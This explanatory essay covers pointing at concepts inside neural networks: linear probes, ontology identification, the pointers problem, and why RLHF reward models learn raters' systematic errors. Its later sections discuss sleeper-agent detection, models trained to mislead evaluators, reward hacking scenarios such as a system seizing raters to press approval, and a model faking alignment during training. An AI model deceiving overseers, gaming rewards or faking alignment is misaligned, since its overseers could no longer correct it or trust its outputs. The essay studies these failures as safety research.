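# Pointing at a concept inside a neural network whose representations are unknown

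## What it means to point at a concept inside a network

A neural network is a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights until the outputs score well on some measure, such as how well they predict the next word of a text or how highly people rate them. Developers choose the data and the measure, but not how the network will represent concepts such as trees, truth or illness, and when training ends they have no record of where those representations are.

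Pointing at a concept means giving a specification that picks out one property of the world, so that someone can find that property in the network's internals or train the network to report or pursue it. The specification might be labelled examples, ratings, a description in words, or a consistency condition that answers must satisfy. A specification that seems to pick out one property often fits others too. For example, the labels in a set of sentences marked "true" and "false" may match what most people believe as well as they match what is true.

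### Activations, directions and probes

A network processes an input layer by layer, and the numbers the layers compute are called activations. Most current language models are transformers, in which every layer adds its output to a running sum. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on networks' internal mechanisms, treats this sum as a shared channel through which the parts of the network exchange information. At layer $\ell$, for input $x$, each position in the text has a vector $h_\ell(x)$ of $d$ numbers, where $d$ is in the thousands for large models.

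Those numbers mostly do not stand for individual concepts such as trees or truth, and a single neuron often responds to several things that seem unrelated. Researchers therefore look for directions, which are vectors in the same $d$-dimensional space along which some property varies.

An invented example with $d = 2$ shows the arithmetic. A network reads reports on bridges. Three of the bridges are sound, and at some layer their reports produce the activations (4, 3), (5, 5) and (6, 4). Three are unsound and produce (1, 0), (0, 1) and (2, 2). Subtracting the average of the unsound group from the average of the sound group gives the difference-of-means direction:

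$$u = (5, 4) - (1, 1) = (4, 3).$$

A bridge's score is the sum of its activations, each multiplied by the matching entry of $u$. The bridge at (5, 5) scores 4 × 5 + 3 × 5 = 35. The sound bridges score 25, 35 and 36, and the unsound ones score 4, 3 and 14, so a cut-off at 19.5, halfway between the two groups' average scores, sorts all six correctly.

A linear probe does the same job with a fitted direction. It computes $w \cdot h + b$, and training adjusts $w$ and $b$ until the sign of the result matches the labels as often as possible. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the term and found that a linear rule separated the classes more easily in deeper layers. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces the practice back to work on word vectors in 2015. He also points out that the probe and the network are only loosely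 connected, because the network has finished training before the probe starts and the probe has its own dataset and labels.

The probe is restricted to a linear rule because a more flexible one can memorise the labels, or work out the property itself from partial information. Belinkov describes a check that Hewitt and Liang proposed in 2019. It retrains the probe on randomly assigned labels and subtracts its accuracy on them from its accuracy on the real labels. The gap tended to be large for linear probes and small for non-linear ones, so the high accuracy of the non-linear probes may have come from memorisation.

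The usual measure of a detector is its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5. Among the six bridges, every sound one scores higher than every unsound one, so all nine pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is 1. If we add another unsound bridge at (4, 4), it scores 28, which is higher than the lowest-scoring sound bridge but lower than the other two. Eleven of the twelve pairs are then in the right order, so the AUROC is about 0.92.

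AUROC values close to 1 can be hard to interpret. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by MacDiarmid and co-workers on "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. MacDiarmid's team built a difference-of-means direction from pairs of prompts that contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. One pair asked whether the assistant was doing something dangerous, answered "yes" in one version and "no" in the other. The resulting detector identified triggered behaviour with an AUROC above 0.99. The team thought this was because triggered and untriggered inputs lay far apart in activation space, so many directions would have separated them. If so, the high score is weak evidence that this direction represents danger.

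A probe only reads. To steer a network, a researcher changes the activations partway through the computation, for example by adding a direction, and lets the remaining layers carry on from the altered numbers. Adding (4, 3) to the unsound bridge at (0, 1) moves it to (4, 4), close to the sound ones. If the network now recommends keeping that bridge open, the later layers respond to something that lies along (4, 3). The researcher can also remove a direction $w$ by projection:

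$$\tilde h = h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w.$$

For the bridge at (5, 5) and $w = (4, 3)$ this leaves (−0.6, 0.8), whose score along (4, 3) is zero.

### Two properties that fit the same labels

Suppose that the first number in the example tracks the state of the steel, and the second tracks how good the bridge looks to an inspector standing under it. (Nobody who studies a real network starts with this information.) Let $C(x)$ be the target concept, the property of a situation $x$ that the designers want the network to represent, report or pursue, whatever anyone thinks about $x$. Let $J(x)$ be human judgement, what people would say about $x$ given what they can see and the mistakes they make. Here $C$ is soundness and $J$ is the inspector's verdict. The two agree on the six bridges so far, but differ on the bridges added in the last two rows of the table.

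| Bridges | Activations | Score along (4, 3) | First number only | Second number only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, well kept | (4, 3), (5, 5), (6, 4) | 25, 35, 36 | 4, 5, 6 | 3, 5, 4 |
| Unsound, neglected | (1, 0), (0, 1), (2, 2) | 4, 3, 14 | 1, 0, 2 | 0, 1, 2 |
| Rusted inside, freshly painted | (1, 6) | 22 | 1 | 6 |
| Sound, paint peeling | (5, 0) | 20 | 5 | 0 |

All three scores sort the original six bridges perfectly. In the new pair, the sound bridge scores higher than the rusted one on the first number but lower on the second. The difference-of-means direction mixes steel with paint, and the rusted bridge also scores higher on it, by 22 to 20.

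A larger sample of the same kind would not have helped. If every training label $y_i$ equals both $C(x_i)$ and $J(x_i)$, then a probe that computes $C$ and a probe that computes $J$ make the same predictions and have the same loss on the training set, whether it contains six bridges or six million. Only a case on which $C$ and $J$ differ can distinguish them, and only if whoever supplies the label has some access to $C$. An inspector who cannot see the rust will label the painted bridge sound, and that label counts in favour of $J$. Careless errors tend to average out over many labels, but systematic errors do not, because a network can learn the pattern they follow, such as "fresh paint hides rust".

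Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) write in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that every concept probe needs a labelling function, which assigns each input its value of the concept, and that researchers can find only concepts they have already defined well enough to produce good data. For bridges, getting such data might mean cutting some of them open. It is much less clear how to get it for whether a person is happy, or whether a claim beyond current science is true.

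### Trees in a simulated forest

A model that predicts everything can still lack a way to pick out a particular thing in the world it describes. John Wentworth's essay *Alignment By Default* (2020) explains why. A simulation of a forest that tracks every molecule could predict which branches a storm will bring down and how much shade will fall on a path in June. It contains everything there is to know about trees, but its variables describe molecules, and none of them is "tree". To count the trees, or to build a machine that protects them, someone has to supply a complicated rule that takes in the molecules and returns the trees. The simulation doesn't need this rule to make its predictions, so predictive power doesn't supply it. Wentworth calls the rule the embedding, and by "pointing to" trees, or to human values, he basically means specifying it.

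The forest also shows why the choice of probe matters. A sufficiently elaborate decoder will identify trees from data about molecules, but then most of the knowledge of what a tree is is in the decoder. Barez and colleagues cite an extreme case from 2025, in which Sutter and co-workers showed that a complex enough mapping can match even a randomly initialised network to the causal model a researcher is looking for, so finding a concept with such a mapping establishes very little about the network.

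Trained networks are often easier to read than the simulation. Wentworth observes that many networks with different architectures and datasets embed "tree" simply, as one neuron, one channel, or one direction in the space of a few neurons. He attributes this to "tree" being a natural abstraction, a summary that many different learners would find useful. If something similar holds for what people value, a learner might use $C$ rather than $J$, even when noisy labels could fit both. A learner that already has a compact representation of $C$ could score well by using it, without building a model of the labellers. Wentworth gave this a 10 to 20 per cent chance of working even if the simple embedding exists. The labels would have to be good enough to lead the learner to $C$ but poor enough to keep it from working out how people produced them, and he allows that there may be no labels that meet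 both conditions.

### The pointers problem

An engineer could at least check a fact about a bridge's steel. Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* (2020) deals with targets for which there may be no such fact to check. The essay models a person as a textbook decision-maker who has a world-model of causally linked variables and picks the actions with the highest expected utility. Most of these variables are latent, meaning that the person infers them and never observes them directly. A person observes light, for example, but infers trees, cars and other people's happiness. People's values are mostly functions of these latent variables, and they depend on the variables' actual state, since a person who wants others to be happy does not just want to think that they are.

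In Wentworth's first example, an AI system shows someone pictures from possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. In one world, a genocide is taking place in an obscure country, but no picture draws attention to it, so the person ranks that world about as high as a world without it. In other worlds, mass graves appear in news photographs, and the person ranks those worlds low. The person answers honestly, but a system that learns from the rankings may conclude that people prefer genocides to stay out of the news, in which case it has learned $J$.

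Watching what people choose does not remove the difficulty, even when the chooser is perfectly rational. Suppose someone sees $o$ and picks the action $a$ that maximises $E[u(Z) \mid o, a]$, where $Z$ stands for the latent variables. That person behaves exactly like someone whose utility is

$$u'(o, a) = E[u(Z) \mid o, a],$$

which depends only on what the person sees and does. No record of choices separates caring about $Z$ from caring about one's estimate of $Z$. Choices are also silent about strangers whom the chooser will never affect, although the chooser may well care about them.

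The other example is ghosts. Someone wants ghosts to actually be happy, not just to believe that they are, but ghosts don't exist. A better camera would have exposed the genocide, but no instrument would help here, because the variable in the person's model corresponds to nothing. Wentworth's pointers problem is the general question of which functions of which variables, if any, in the world or in another world-model correspond to the latent variables in a given world-model, and what "correspond" should mean. An AI system that adopts the person's model inherits its mistakes and predicts badly, but a system with a better model may contain nothing on which the person's utility is defined. Wentworth does not think that all concepts are like ghosts. The pattern behind "tree" recurs in many places, and examining one tree yields information about others, so even an alien with a very different world-model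 could recognise it.

Writers on AI alignment earlier called this family of difficulties ontology identification, where an ontology is the set of things and properties a person or model uses to represent the world. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an entry on a website of explanatory articles, considers a target that seems precise, the amount of diamond in the universe, defined as the number of carbon atoms covalently bound to four other carbon atoms. (The diamond in a guarded vault, from a later thought experiment about honest reporting, is a separate example.) Even with this definition, the designers may lack two kinds of knowledge. They may not know what carbon is ultimately made of, which the entry calls unknown substrate. Or they may know exactly what diamond is but not how the agent's model encodes it, which the entry calls unknown representation and which is also the problem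 with the forest.

Arbital illustrates the problem with AIXI, an idealised agent that considers all computable explanations of its sensory input. Each explanation is a program whose output is easy to interpret, because it has to match the bits arriving from the agent's webcam. The program's internal representations could be in any format, and there is no general rule for getting from a program that predicts well to a count of diamonds. If the agent is rewarded for pictures of diamonds, it will produce pictures instead of diamonds. Fixing the format in advance also fails. Suppose the agent may consider only universes made of classical atoms, so that counting carbon bonds is easy. Because the real universe is quantum, the simplest hypothesis left to the agent is a gigantic computer, built of classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to the webcam. The agent would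 then try to make diamonds in the imaginary classical universe that contains the computer.

Translating a concept into a new ontology can also require decisions that never came up in the old one. An agent that has just discovered neutrons must decide whether carbon-14 counts as carbon. The entry compares this with people who come to see minds as assemblies of parts and then have to ask whether a chimpanzee is a person. Learning more physics does not answer that question, and a better probe presumably would not either.

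### Representing a concept, locating it and acting on it

Whether a network represents a concept, where it does so, and whether it acts on the concept are separate questions that are easy to confuse. Evidence for a yes to one is often little help in answering the others. The molecular forest, for example, represents trees in a thin sense, but nobody can say where. A successful probe shows that information about a property is present in the activations of some layer, and a linear probe also supplies a candidate direction. A failed probe does not show that the property is absent, as Barez and colleagues warn, because the network may encode it in a form that the probe cannot read. A direction that works may also capture only part of how the network represents the concept. In their example, researchers have found a direction that steers a language model towards or away from refusing requests,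 but the model may still represent refusal in other places and other forms.

Information about a property can also be present in a network's activations without the network using it. Belinkov describes a 2021 experiment in which he, Ravichander and Hovy trained models on data where some linguistic property had the same value in every example, so it could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the models' activations. Testing whether a network uses a property requires an intervention. Researchers can project the direction out and see whether behaviour changes. If it does, the network was probably relying on the removed information, although the projection may also have damaged other concepts. If it does not, the network may be using a redundant copy elsewhere. Researchers can also try patching, which means taking the component along the direction from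 an input that has the property, inserting it while the network processes an input that lacks it, and checking whether the output changes.

Even a clear result from such a test doesn't separate $C$ from $J$ if the direction mixes them. Adding (4, 3) to a bridge's activations makes the network represent both the steel and the paint as better, so the test would succeed just as well if the network closed bridges for being ugly rather than rusty.

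## Ratings of happiness: why a model trained on judgements learns the judgements

Nobody can measure happiness directly, so a developer who wants a model to learn it will probably ask people to judge it. Eli Tyre and John Wentworth discuss this case in a written dialogue, *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* (2023). Tyre proposes giving a powerful AI system a trillion examples of situations he would call happy, such as picnics, trips to a water park and reading a book on a rainy day, along with similar situations he would not call happy, such as a camping trip that the campers hated.

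Tyre doesn't expect the system to learn exactly his concept of happiness, which is itself vague. He hopes that a trillion examples will settle everything that matters about it. He wouldn't mind if the system decided that computer emulations of people can be happy, but he would be horrified if it also counted bodies that act as if they are having fun but experience nothing. Wentworth doubts that vagueness makes the task easier. If Alice asks for a "flurgle" and isn't sure whether she means a chair, a petunia or a volcano, Bob doesn't satisfy her by handing her a petunia. Tyre answers that a trillion labels are more like a very long game of twenty questions.

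But every answer in that game comes from a person looking at a scene, so the labels are values of $J$. That person would give the same answer about a picnic if everyone there looked the same but felt nothing.

### Random errors and systematic errors

Let $y$ be the label on scene $x$, with 1 for "happy" and 0 for "unhappy". The model outputs a number $f(x)$ between 0 and 1, and training adjusts the model to lower the average mismatch between $f(x)$ and $y$. Under the two usual measures of mismatch, squared error and log loss, the lowest possible average belongs to

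$$f^*(x) = P(y = 1 \mid x),$$

the probability that a rater labels $x$ happy. $C$ does not appear in this formula. It affects the best prediction only through its effect on what raters do.

Suppose careless clicking flips 5 per cent of the labels at random. Then $f^*$ is 0.95 for happy scenes and 0.05 for unhappy ones. The most likely label is still the true one, so rounding the prediction to 0 or 1 recovers $C$. This is why models can tolerate a lot of random label noise.

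Now suppose that raters never misclick, but in 5 per cent of the scenes miserable people smile for the camera, and raters always label these scenes happy. For these staged scenes, $f^*$ is 1. A model that computes $C$ matches 95 per cent of the labels, while one that computes $J$ matches all of them. In Tyre's set of a trillion, 50 billion labels would be evidence against $C$, and collecting more would only add to the evidence for $J$.

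The model approves staged scenes whether or not it can recognise staging. If it can't, it approves them because they look like happy scenes. If it can, it approves them because it has learned that raters do. In that case, its activations contain the information that a scene is staged, and a probe might recover it.

A system rewarded according to the model's predictions gains by hiding misery even if raters recognise most staged scenes. If they mistake 30 per cent of these scenes for happy ones, the most likely label for a staged scene is the true one, but the best prediction is 0.3, compared with 0 for an openly miserable scene.

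Staging is an extreme case, but people often make systematic mistakes about happiness. Wentworth recalls a day at a theme park where he spent 95 per cent of the time in queues, which make up about 30 per cent of his memory of the day. He also recalls research finding that a long commute hurts people's happiness much more than they expect, and a crippling injury usually much less. A commenter on the dialogue adds an example of people saying what sounds good. Asked the most it is worth spending to save one child from leukaemia, most people will say there is no limit, and a system that took this literally would spend everything on the first child.

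### Picking the best of many candidates

Developers often use a model of people's ratings to train a second model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they collect ratings or comparisons of a language model's outputs, train a reward model to predict them, and then train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Because the last step searches for whatever scores best, it makes the reward model's rare errors common.

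The simplest version generates $n$ candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose that 1 per cent of candidates are staged and that these outscore all the others, perhaps because actors smile more broadly than happy people do. The winner is staged unless all $n$ candidates are genuine, so

$$P(\text{winner is staged}) = 1 - 0.99^n.$$

Suppose a reward model rates 99 per cent of randomly chosen candidates correctly. The chance that the same model gets at least one rating wrong is 1 per cent for one candidate, about 10 per cent for ten, about 63 per cent for 100 and about 99 per cent for 500.

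According to Tyre, a model loses reward during training when raters catch a misrepresentation and gains reward when they miss one, so it learns to produce fewer of the kind they catch and more of the kind they miss. Over time this could turn accidental misrepresentation into sophisticated deception. He considers having people rate a fixed collection of descriptions, taken from fiction or news reports, so that no system adapts its outputs to the raters. The same problem then arises with the reward model trained on those ratings, because the system will adapt its outputs to that model.

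What puzzles Tyre is why it should be catastrophic for a reward model to be a little off in a predictable direction. Wentworth replies that a little off is fine, provided that it is only a little off everywhere. A short calculation supports him. Let $C$ now be a graded score, and suppose that the reward model's score $r$ is always within $\delta$ of it. If the search picks $\hat x$ and the truly best candidate is $x^*$, then

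$$C(\hat x) \ge r(\hat x) - \delta \ge r(x^*) - \delta \ge C(x^*) - 2\delta,$$

so however many candidates there are, the loss is at most $2\delta$. The staged scenes break this bound because the reward model is completely wrong about them. Wentworth thinks that human ratings are "spectacularly far off" from what people want in many situations, and a powerful system would search through many situations that no rater has considered.

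The figures of 63 and 99 per cent also depend on staged scenes getting the top scores. If real happiness could earn higher ratings than acting, a longer search would find real happiness. Another commenter, who has proved theorems about this with Drake Thomas, says more generally that if a rating is the sum of true value and error, very strong selection can still deliver high true value when extreme values are more common than extreme errors. Someone objects in reply that a bad proxy may not be such a sum, because the true value may not affect it outside familiar situations. For happiness, much depends on whether a perfect score is easier to fake or to earn, and faking looks easier for a system that can control what the raters see.

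### Yudkowsky's point 20

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives a stronger version of the argument in point 20 of *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect powerful AI to kill everyone. He describes raters' errors as "regular, compactly describable, predictable", so a learner can represent them. The best explanation of human answers therefore includes the errors, which he calls a fact about the environment and not about the optimiser. He argues that a system that perfectly learned and perfectly maximised what the raters reward would kill them. The formula for $f^*$ supports his claim about the environment up to a point, since it contains nothing about the learner, and a more capable learner would only get closer to $f^*$.

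Points 18 and 19 describe how a system trained on wrong ratings could end up killing its raters. According to point 18, a reward signal that people generate can't reliably measure whether an action was good, because deceiving or replacing those people also produces high reward. Point 19 extends this to any sensor. For example, nobody knows a function of webcam images that gives a high score only in worlds where the people outside the picture are safe.

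Wentworth accepts point 20 but notes that it covers only a system that tries hard to maximise the ratings. It does not establish that training on labelled scenes produces such a system, so it is compatible with a model that learns happiness from the labels and works as intended. Yudkowsky argues in point 16 that training on a reward does not reliably produce a system that pursues that reward. His example is humans, whom natural selection shaped for reproductive fitness but who mostly pursue other things. Wentworth understands him to expect a system with some alien goal that is neither $C$ nor $J$.

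Wentworth expects something different. He imagines a system that reasons with concepts roughly like ours and has a planner that takes one of them as its target. He guesses that the system would learn a concept close to human happiness, possibly from unlabelled data. But he guesses that the planner would end up aimed at the system's concept of the rating process instead, because aiming at high ratings earns more reward whenever ratings and happiness differ during training.

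Such a system's behaviour after training depends on the details of that concept. If the concept is about how the world would look in a few snapshots, the system perfects whatever the camera would see and uses the rest of the universe to do so. If it is about the actual raters in their building, the system locks them into mechanical suits that keep pressing the thumbs-up button. If it is about the software that records their verdicts, the system fills the database with thumbs-up entries, which Wentworth counts as the luckier outcome.

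### Tyre's reply: simpler concepts may come first

Tyre finds it hard to believe that nothing else would survive training. Developers will surely penalise a model for locking people into suits, at least in simulation. Early in training, the model won't have a detailed picture of the rating process, and "don't hurt the humans" is a much simpler explanation for the penalties. That idea could shape the model's motivation before it can understand how its ratings are produced. Tyre also considers a scenario, which he calls bizarre, that reverses the usual story about deceptive AI. In it, a model that has come to care about people recognises the raters' errors, plays along so that training doesn't change its values, and stops once training is over.

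His hope requires the model to generalise by the right amount. A model that learns only not to stab people with pine-handled knives may treat stabbing them with birch-handled knives as acceptable. It has to learn something like "do not violate people's bodies" from penalties for stabbing, shooting and freezing people. But if it generalises further, to "do what gets high ratings", each penalty teaches it only what the raters dislike and gives it no concern for the people it could harm.

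Wentworth replies that the simulated penalties can reinforce the wrong reasoning. Suppose the model has an accurate picture of its own training. When it has the chance to put simulated people in suits, it predicts that the real raters outside the simulation would disapprove, so it refrains, and training strengthens that reasoning. If it then gets the chance to put the real raters in suits, the same reasoning leads it to predict excellent ratings, and it goes ahead. This can happen without any plan to deceive, even if the model has only ever maximised the reward from the current episode.

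He grants that a model might also learn fixed habits, as people have instincts, and that a habit of not harming people could be directly useful. But he expects a system to be general mainly because it plans with concepts, so habits should matter less in more capable systems. Tyre isn't convinced, because he regards GPT-4 as fairly general but guesses that it is closer to a pile of overlapping heuristics. It also seems to him that evolution aimed humans remarkably well at social status, a concept whose outward signs differ between cultures.

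The derivation above supports Wentworth only in the limit. It identifies the best predictor of the labels, but not the path training takes towards it or where training stops. Tyre's argument is about that path, and the dialogue includes no experiment that would show whether a concept learned early lasts. Tyre ends up accepting Wentworth's reasoning about as far as he is willing to accept any argument about superintelligence.

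Even if the raters knew everything, their ratings would not determine whether the system learns $C$ or $J$, because the two would agree on every training scene. Wentworth points out that the system might still optimize for ratings that indicate people are happy, rather than for people being happy, and the difference would appear only after training.

### The window for alignment by default

*Alignment By Default* raises the hope that labels might be good enough to suggest $C$ but too noisy to reveal $J$. This depends on the learner stopping short of the best predictor of the labels.

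A calculation with invented numbers shows what determines the size of this window. Suppose that of every 100 scenes, 50 are happy, 45 are openly unhappy and 5 are staged, meaning unhappy but labelled "happy". A predictor's error on a label to which it gave probability $p$ is $\log_2(1/p)$ bits. A predictor given only $C$ can assign the label "happy" a probability of 1 for happy scenes, but it has to assign that label a probability of 0.1 for unhappy scenes, because 5 of those 50 are staged. Its average error is 0.23 bits per label, while a predictor given $J$ makes no error.

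Suppose that the learner already has $C$ and would need an extra 10,000 bits to describe the raters' habits. If it trades accuracy against simplicity bit for bit, it will keep $C$ up to about 43,000 labels and then switch to $J$. If misclicks flip 30 per cent of all labels at random, the advantage of $J$ falls to 0.02 bits per label, and the learner switches at about 460,000 labels. The noise therefore delays the switch roughly tenfold, but the learner still switches long before a trillion labels. Tyre's early stage of training would fall before the switch.

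Wentworth gives about a 70 per cent chance that systems trained for prediction end up with a simple embedding of human values. Combined with his 10 to 20 per cent for the step from labels to $C$, this gives roughly 10 per cent overall. He suggests perhaps half that for the long run, since the first system would have to pass its values on to the systems it helps to build. In later comments he stresses that he is fairly confident only that the things people care about, such as trees, cars and other people, are natural abstractions. He is much less sure about the values themselves, which vary more between cultures.

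One of the essay's readers objected that a model that predicts very well will have concepts of what people say about values, probably a separate one for each of several groups, as well as a concept of human values. If the labels come from what people say, one of those concepts will fit them better. Wentworth agreed and said this was basically where his 10 to 20 per cent came from. The objection removes the 10,000 bits from the calculation. A language model learns to predict what people say before anyone shows it a rating, so it may already have $J$. If it does, the first few staged scenes are enough to favour $J$. The same reader suggested temporarily removing the concepts of what people say, which might be easier to find inside a network than the values themselves, but did not expect this to work.

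If the scheme gets as far as being tried, Wentworth worries most about deception, by which he means a system that training has shaped to look right, whether or not it intends to mislead. Developers would try various training objectives and keep the systems that seemed to do what people want, which is another best-of-$n$ search, this time scored by the developers' own judgement.

### What raters miss

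Experiments on language models can test some of this, because researchers can check whether a factual answer or a computer program is correct and compare that with raters' judgements. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, asked one group of crowdworkers to score 900 outputs for overall quality on a scale from 1 to 5. Another group checked the same outputs for ten kinds of error. A regression of the scores on the errors showed that refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most. Factual errors and misrepresentations of the request counted for much less, so a single quality score can hide them.

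The researchers then varied the tone by giving the models hidden instructions to answer either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or authoritatively, as if very knowledgeable. Crowdworkers checked the outputs for errors and were told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers carefully checked a subset of 300. The table gives the share of outputs, excluding refusals, in which each group found factual errors.

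| Requested tone | Crowdworkers | Authors |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers rated the authoritative answers the most accurate, while the authors rated them the least accurate. The cautious answers tended to be shorter, with fewer claims that could be wrong. The 300 checked outputs cover five settings, so each percentage in the last column comes from a few dozen outputs, and the authors were not neutral judges. Even so, the crowdworkers' mistakes clearly follow a pattern that a reward model could learn.

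Training on ratings may make models more assertive, but this is less certain. Assertiveness correlated with overall quality scores at 0.68, but Hosking and colleagues could not tell which caused the other. Llama 2 13B, which Meta had trained with RLHF, was more assertive than the other models at the same level of quality. However, the models also differed in other ways, and Hosking and colleagues call this evidence preliminary.

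### Models that learn to mislead their evaluators

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested the full sequence from ratings to trained model in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They distinguish three rewards: whether an output is correct, whether a human evaluator under time pressure accepts it, and the automatic score used in training. For a question with a known answer, these are $C$, $J$ and an approximation to $J$.

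In one task, a model with 7 billion parameters read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. The team trained it separately against two reward models, one that imitated people's evaluations of such arguments and one that had learned from general preferences on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. In the other task, a second model of the same size wrote programs. The team had too few human evaluations of programs to train a reward model, so it rewarded any program that passed the problem's two easiest tests. This was meant to imitate human evaluators, who in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

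The team then hired 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per answer, and 10 students with programming experience, who had ten minutes per program. On 250 questions for each task, they evaluated outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which. Approval rose by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points, while correctness barely changed.

| Training reward | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs they approved, before and after |
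|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After training, the question-answering model defended wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence and stopped contradicting itself. The programs became harder to read, so evaluators had to rely on their own tests. One wrong program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8 per cent of the benchmark's full set. The earlier model's attempt had passed 58.3 per cent of the full set. When the team trained on actual correctness instead, correctness improved and wrong outputs misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem.

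The team also looked for the problem in the activations of its own programming model, using a probe similar to the one that had worked well on sleeper agents. The probe did little better than guessing, though a failed probe doesn't show that the information is absent.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll have since seriously challenged these results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They reviewed the code and reported major bugs that made the training set-up unrealistic and especially easy to exploit. When they corrected the problems in one of the experiments and ran it again, they found no evidence for the original claims. In a forum version of the critique, *Is the evidence in Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans*, they still write that optimising for human feedback clearly creates incentives to mislead people, in theory and in practice. If they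 are right about the bugs, we can't use the table to estimate how often ordinary RLHF produces misleading models, or how large the effect is when it does.

### How closely reward models follow their raters

According to the derivation, a good enough reward model will compute $J$, but real ones fall well short. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti et al., 2025) examined a small open-source reward model on 160,800 pairs of responses in which a person had marked one response as better. Before training on these pairs, the model gave the better-marked response the higher score in 57 per cent of them. After training, it did so in 74 per cent, so it still scored the rejected response higher in about a quarter of the pairs it had trained on.

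The disagreements were partly systematic. The researchers had GPT-4 Turbo judge the same responses for helpfulness and harmlessness. It agreed with the human label on 86 per cent of the pairs where the reward model agreed with that label both before and after training, but on only 34 per cent of those where the reward model disagreed both times. This could support alignment by default, if the two separately trained models share an idea of helpfulness that is better than the individual labels. But many of the pairs were ambiguous, and the models could instead share a mistake. The experiment had no independent measure of $C$ to decide between these explanations.

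Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) looked for the mistakes directly in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*. They had a language model propose features that a reward model might favour, such as a closing phrase or a style of formatting. Other language models then rewrote responses to create pairs that differed, as far as possible, only in one proposed feature. A feature counted as a bias if the reward model scored responses with it higher on average, while a separate judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, preferred responses without it. The most promising candidates went through further rounds of variation.

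The team applied the method to Skywork-V2-8B, which at the time led a prominent ranking of reward models. Of 17 candidate biases, 10 held up on new data. For questions about political opinions, the reward model gave higher scores to responses with triple spaces between the words. The search found this feature by chance, after a typing error in one sampled response led to tests of typographic variations. For questions about made-up events, the reward model gave higher scores to responses with specific false details. Adding such details raised the score by 2.5 points on average, but the judge preferred the version with them only 16 per cent of the time.

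The judge in these tests is a language model standing in for people, so the results show where two models disagree and are only indirect evidence about $C$. The two biases probably have different origins. Raters are unlikely to like triple spaces, so that preference looks like the reward model's own error. The preference for confident false detail could well come from the raters, given what Hosking and colleagues found, and Wang and colleagues speculate that rewards of this kind may be one reason why language models become more convincing during RLHF. A bias's origin affects whether people notice it. Wen and colleagues point out that people can reject an output that exploits only the reward model, because they can see that it is bad. If the output exploits a weakness that the raters share, more checking by the same raters will not reveal it.

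## Weak labels and strong models: how much labelling error is inherited

A model that fits its labels closely enough will also learn the labellers' systematic errors. The main objection is that, in some experiments, large networks have learned the right answer from labels that were mostly wrong, as in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (Rolnick, Veit and colleagues, 2017).

### Training on mostly wrong labels

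Rolnick and colleagues started with correctly labelled images and, for each one, added $m$ more with random labels. On MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, they raised $m$ to 100. A random label is right one time in ten, so at $m = 100$ a picture of a 3 is labelled "3" about 11 times in 101 and labelled as each of the other digits about 10 times. A network trained on this data still classified 91 per cent of the test images correctly. On CIFAR-10, which has ten kinds of object, accuracy was above 85 per cent with ten random labels for every correct one.

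The formula for the best predictor explains this. For a picture of a 3, the best prediction is

$$P(\text{"3"}) = \frac{1 + m/10}{1 + m}, \qquad P(\text{any other digit}) = \frac{m/10}{1 + m}.$$

At $m = 20$ these are 14.3 and 9.5 per cent. The network answers with the digit it gives the highest probability, so it still picks the right one however large $m$ is. But a larger $m$ requires more data. To reach 90 per cent accuracy, the network needed 2,000 correct labels when there were ten random labels per correct one, and 10,000 when there were fifty.

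Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) proved a version of this for unlimited data in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*. If errors are spread evenly across the wrong classes, certain networks approach the best possible accuracy as long as the share of wrong labels is below $(K-1)/K$, where $K$ is the number of classes. For ten digits the limit is 90 per cent, just above the 89 per cent of wrong labels in the hardest MNIST test.

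Real labellers favour particular mistakes, so Rolnick and colleagues also skewed the noise towards certain digits, such as those networks most often confuse with the correct digit. Accuracy hardly changed until the most common wrong label was nearly as common as the correct label.

Zack Davis, who writes about AI alignment, used these results against Yudkowsky's point 20. In one of his fictional dialogues, a character asks why biased human ratings should lead to death rather than just a small loss of performance, if a network can cope with twenty wrong labels for every correct one. Davis later corrected "wrong" to "noisy", since some random labels are right by chance. If the right digit has to be more common than each of the nine wrong digits, there must be fewer than nine wrong labels for each right one.

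The design of the experiments affects his question, though the correction doesn't. Rolnick and colleagues let the wrong labels depend on the correct class but "not on the image itself". With the staged scenes, the right label is still the most common one for unhappy scenes overall, but scenes of miserable people smiling never get it, so a network that can recognise such scenes will learn to call them happy.

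A network can therefore learn $C$ only if the right label is the most common one for every kind of input the network can distinguish. Errors from careless clicking usually meet this condition, and so does confusion between similar categories if it occurs at random within each category. The errors in point 20 don't meet it, because they are predictable from the input.

### A small model supervises a large one

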